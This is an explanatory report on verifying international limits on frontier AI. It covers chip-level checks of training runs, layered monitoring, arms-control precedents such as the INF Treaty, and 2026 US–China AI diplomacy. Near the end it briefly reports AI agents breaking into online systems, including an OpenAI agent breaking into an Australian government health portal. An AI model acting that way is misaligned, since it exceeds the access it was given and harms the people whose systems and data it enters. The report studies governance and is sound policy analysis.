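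### Checking training runs through the chips

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on the fact that each chip's memory holds some of a large model's weights during training. Software built into the chip would copy these weights at random moments and save a fingerprint of the copy. The developer would keep the copied weights and a transcript of the training, including the data and settings. If an inspector found a fingerprint on a chip, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. The two sides would then re-run parts of the training to check that the transcript was genuine.

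Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a share q of all the chips carries a trace of a forbidden run, the probability of finding at least one such chip in a sample of s is

1 − (1 − q)^s

If q is 1%, a sample of 230 chips gives a 90% chance of success. Shavit estimated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 calculations, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of its completion. With 10 million chips in existence, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

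A run of 10^27 calculations would leave traces on a hundred times as many chips, so about 2,300 checks a year would be enough. But a limit that high would allow very capable models, including most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

Shavit presented the plan as a design with unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Inspectors cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. It was also unclear whether inspectors could always detect a forged transcript. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it without leaving a trace.

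### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues try to make up for weaknesses like these by combining six largely independent methods, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it would detect | What it would miss | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Forbidden work, from signed records of the code and data that each chip used | Work on chips without these features, or whose protection someone has broken | Basic versions do, but a government could probably defeat them |
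| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Traffic that the taps cannot reach or decrypt | Only in research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with partial re-runs of training | Computing that the declared work does not explain, and false transcripts | Misuse small enough to pass for measurement error | Simple sensors do; reliable ways to interpret them do not |
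| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about and will report | Projects run by a few loyal people | Yes in other fields, but no AI treaty uses one |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Well-rehearsed lies | Yes in other fields, and they could start quickly |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans, without the other side's consent | Well-guarded projects | Yes, though agencies may be unable to share their evidence |

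Security features in chips could provide the most precise evidence, but their record is poor. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this cost because engineers can add them to existing data centres. Both countries could examine the designs of these devices and take random units apart to look for hidden transmitters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a June 2026 paper, proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic even if neither side trusts the other's processors. It does not address undeclared chips, and no tap or meter can detect a data centre it isn't connected to. To find undeclared data centres, inspectors would have to track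 chips from manufacture to disposal.

Whistleblowers and interviews are useful because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 95%. For a team of 30, it would be only 26%. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and these methods will become less effective.

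Fear can also silence a large group. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme to make them. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, yet Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspections. If foreign inspectors had held regular private meetings with staff, they might have learned the programme's scale sooner.

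Combining verification layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. But if the same hackers could defeat the chips, the taps and the sensors, all three together would provide little more protection than one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to data centres as feasible today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Governments also have plenty of designs for agreements to choose from. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. However, the technical measures still lack testing against people who are trying hard to cheat.

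The highest of the four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-4, would combine several of these methods inside a company. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and suggest that it could one day verify American and Chinese cooperation on basic safety standards. Auditors at this level could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a widely used form of encryption. Governments would probably have to take part, and some auditors would need security clearances. Brundage and colleagues did not expect such audits to be feasible before late 2027. Even a perfect audit of every known developer would not show whether a country's army had its own data centre.

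Most of these methods track computing power, which is only one source of progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that developers could keep improving their models through better data and algorithms, and considers how to verify limits on research itself. This would be harder, because ideas are easier to hide than data centres. But researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and few people can currently do frontier research.

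### When monitoring exposes too much

Governments could ease fears of secret cheating on arms agreements by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments rarely limit their weapons mainly because inspections would also reveal other information. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to win a war or an arms race. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

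In their model, one country decides whether to arm in secret. If we ignore the small discount for delay, it will keep to an agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the country can gain from the agreement, G is what it gains from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from ending the agreement, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

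Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 2, G is 8 and k is 0.4. The temptation is 1.2, so monitors must detect at least half of unfinished efforts. If the country can safely allow monitoring that detects up to 70%, any level between 50% and 70% will work. If it can safely allow only 40%, no agreement is possible, even though both countries would be better off with one. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both countries can arm.

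Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, but the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials interpreted his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons.

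Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships because spies could easily count ships under construction. They failed to limit air forces, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how weak its defences were. A large data centre is like a warship under construction in that satellites can often spot it. But like an aircraft factory, it has both civilian and military uses, and satellites cannot show whether its chips are being used to design medicines or cyberweapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the wider dilemma for governments, which want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

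### A foreign inspector in a data centre

A Chinese inspector might visit a data centre in Virginia to check how much computing power an American company has used so far to train its next model, and whether the model has passed certain tests. The same visit could reveal the company's training methods, its customers' data and the building's weak points. The most valuable secret is the model itself. Someone who copied its weights could use it the same day, whereas a Soviet inspector could not take a missile home.

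Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could let the inspector test the model without seeing it. Both sides would read the test program in advance. The hardware would then run it and release only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted the technique with Anthropic, but current chips are probably not secure enough to withstand a hostile government.

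A second approach is to build a small computing centre that both countries guard. The inspecting country would supply and run the machines in an inner room. The host would control the outer room, block radio signals and search everyone who left, so that a lot of information could go in but very little could come out. Shavit suggests moving individual chips to a neutral site after removing their storage, which would keep foreign inspectors out of the data centre.

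These methods would protect a model's weights much better than they would protect strategic information. A single "fail" result could reveal that a country has a model capable of shutting down a power grid. The number and location of chips are also sensitive, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A neutral organisation could collect the details and report only whether each country had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this would solve the problem in principle, but both countries would have to believe the organisation was impartial and could keep a secret.

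The trade-off is mildest where a data centre holds no other sensitive information. Governments could make inspections easier by moving military work out of commercial data centres, but they would then have to decide whether anyone may inspect the military ones.

### How the INF Treaty narrowed its inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but many of the banned missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night. Each country therefore needed inspectors on the other's territory.

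In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union thought the Americans wanted to study its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

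The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower plan with permanent monitoring at one production site in each country. The Soviet site was at Votkinsk, where workers assembled a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what left it. A scanner could show whether a missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. By then, Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

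By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American negotiators knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, no one had the authority to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Good inspections had helped both countries carry out the treaty, but they were not enough to keep both countries in it.

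The nearest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk is the gate of a chip factory. Very few factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips that leave and track them to declared data centres. This would limit how much computing power a country could build up in secret, but inspectors would still not know what the declared chips were doing. A permitted missile stays permitted after it leaves the factory, whereas a chip used for weather forecasting can later be used to train a forbidden model.

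### Joint tests among friendly governments

Governments have made the most practical progress on testing methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was set up in 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AI Security Institute, 2026). CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members confirmed the new mandate and name at a December meeting in San Diego.

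The network has run three joint testing exercises. The third, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and testers looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The AI Security Institute lists participants from every member except the United States.

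Shared methods make governments' results comparable, as they do for companies, and any agreement that limits what models can do will depend on such methods. But the exercises do not make any member answerable to the others for what its companies do. China is not a member, so the network does not connect the United States and China, the two countries whose rivalry matters most.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

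In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

Next, during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House document does not specify which agencies will run the channel, how it will work or which incidents they should report.

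Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would fit Triolo's description if it crossed a border, but probably not Chan's.

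Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no national law that requires this of AI developers. California has such a law, but state officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its reporting threshold, and the reports it requires are confidential. Both the White House and Beijing could therefore learn of an incident from the newspapers.

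President Trump also made clear that he was offering little, saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not slow down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific the next day, in an interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

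China's account was vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That sentence does not mention military operations. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

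Governments cannot hold each other to a promise if they dispute its wording. Even with clear wording, a promise that officers will consider each target before approving it would be among the hardest to verify. Power meters can help reveal a large training run, but no sensor can show a foreign government whether an officer thought about a target or pressed "approve" without looking.

### Secret programmes and unequal powers

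Sceptics can accept that verification might work in commercial data centres and still expect it to fail where it matters most, because a government that wanted a decisive military advantage would do the work in a secret facility with carefully chosen staff. The six layers of verification are also meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. An army could take a model that a company had trained legally, adapt it on far fewer chips and use it for cyberattacks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small military systems may often be enough for narrow purposes.

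A general ban on military AI looks impossible to verify for now. A limit on the largest training runs is more realistic, because a secret project would still need many chips, people to install them, and a lot of electricity. A government that cheated might hide all of this, but it would have to spend more and risk discovery at each stage.

Unequal power is another obstacle. A country that believes it is well ahead sees little to gain from a shared limit, and one that is behind may suspect that the limit is meant to keep it there. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

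Smaller countries have even less influence. VOA reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health data. Australia can complain to Washington or take OpenAI to court, but it has no frontier developer that it could offer to restrain in exchange. Nuclear inspections already have this imbalance. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members must accept inspections to show that they are not building any. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could similarly leave other governments subject to rules they did not help write.

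Smaller countries also lack the intelligence agencies to check compliance themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that they could rely on the United States to expose Chinese violations and on China to expose American ones. This would work only as long as neither found it convenient to overlook the other's violations.

### Starting with incident notices

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would enforce one. That seems right for a limit on training. A country that slows down alone could lose its lead, so it would want reliable verification before agreeing to a limit. Governments have much less to lose from an incident notice. The sender gives up some information and suffers some embarrassment, and the receiver loses little if the notice is incomplete.

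Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory break into a Chinese hospital's computers, and the Chinese government cannot tell whether this is an accident or an attack by American intelligence. Within hours, the American government sends the name of the laboratory, the times of the intrusion, the accounts the agents used and a way to shut them out. Chinese technicians compare this information with the hospital's logs. If the two match, the Chinese government has some reason to believe the next notice. If the American government calls the intrusion an accident but the logs show a month of careful theft, the Chinese government learns not to trust such notices.

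After several dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. The agreement did not limit the number of ships in either navy. Naval officers from the two countries then met every year to go through incidents and complaints, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

A channel between governments is useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for discussing AI might be easier to keep open if it were run by technical staff who already knew each other, because they could exchange information without waiting for ministers to agree on who was to blame.

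Small steps can also prepare governments for a better political moment. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Such an opening may be short. Governments that had already agreed on test methods, tried out sensors and exchanged incident notices could use it to negotiate limits without first having to work out how to check them.
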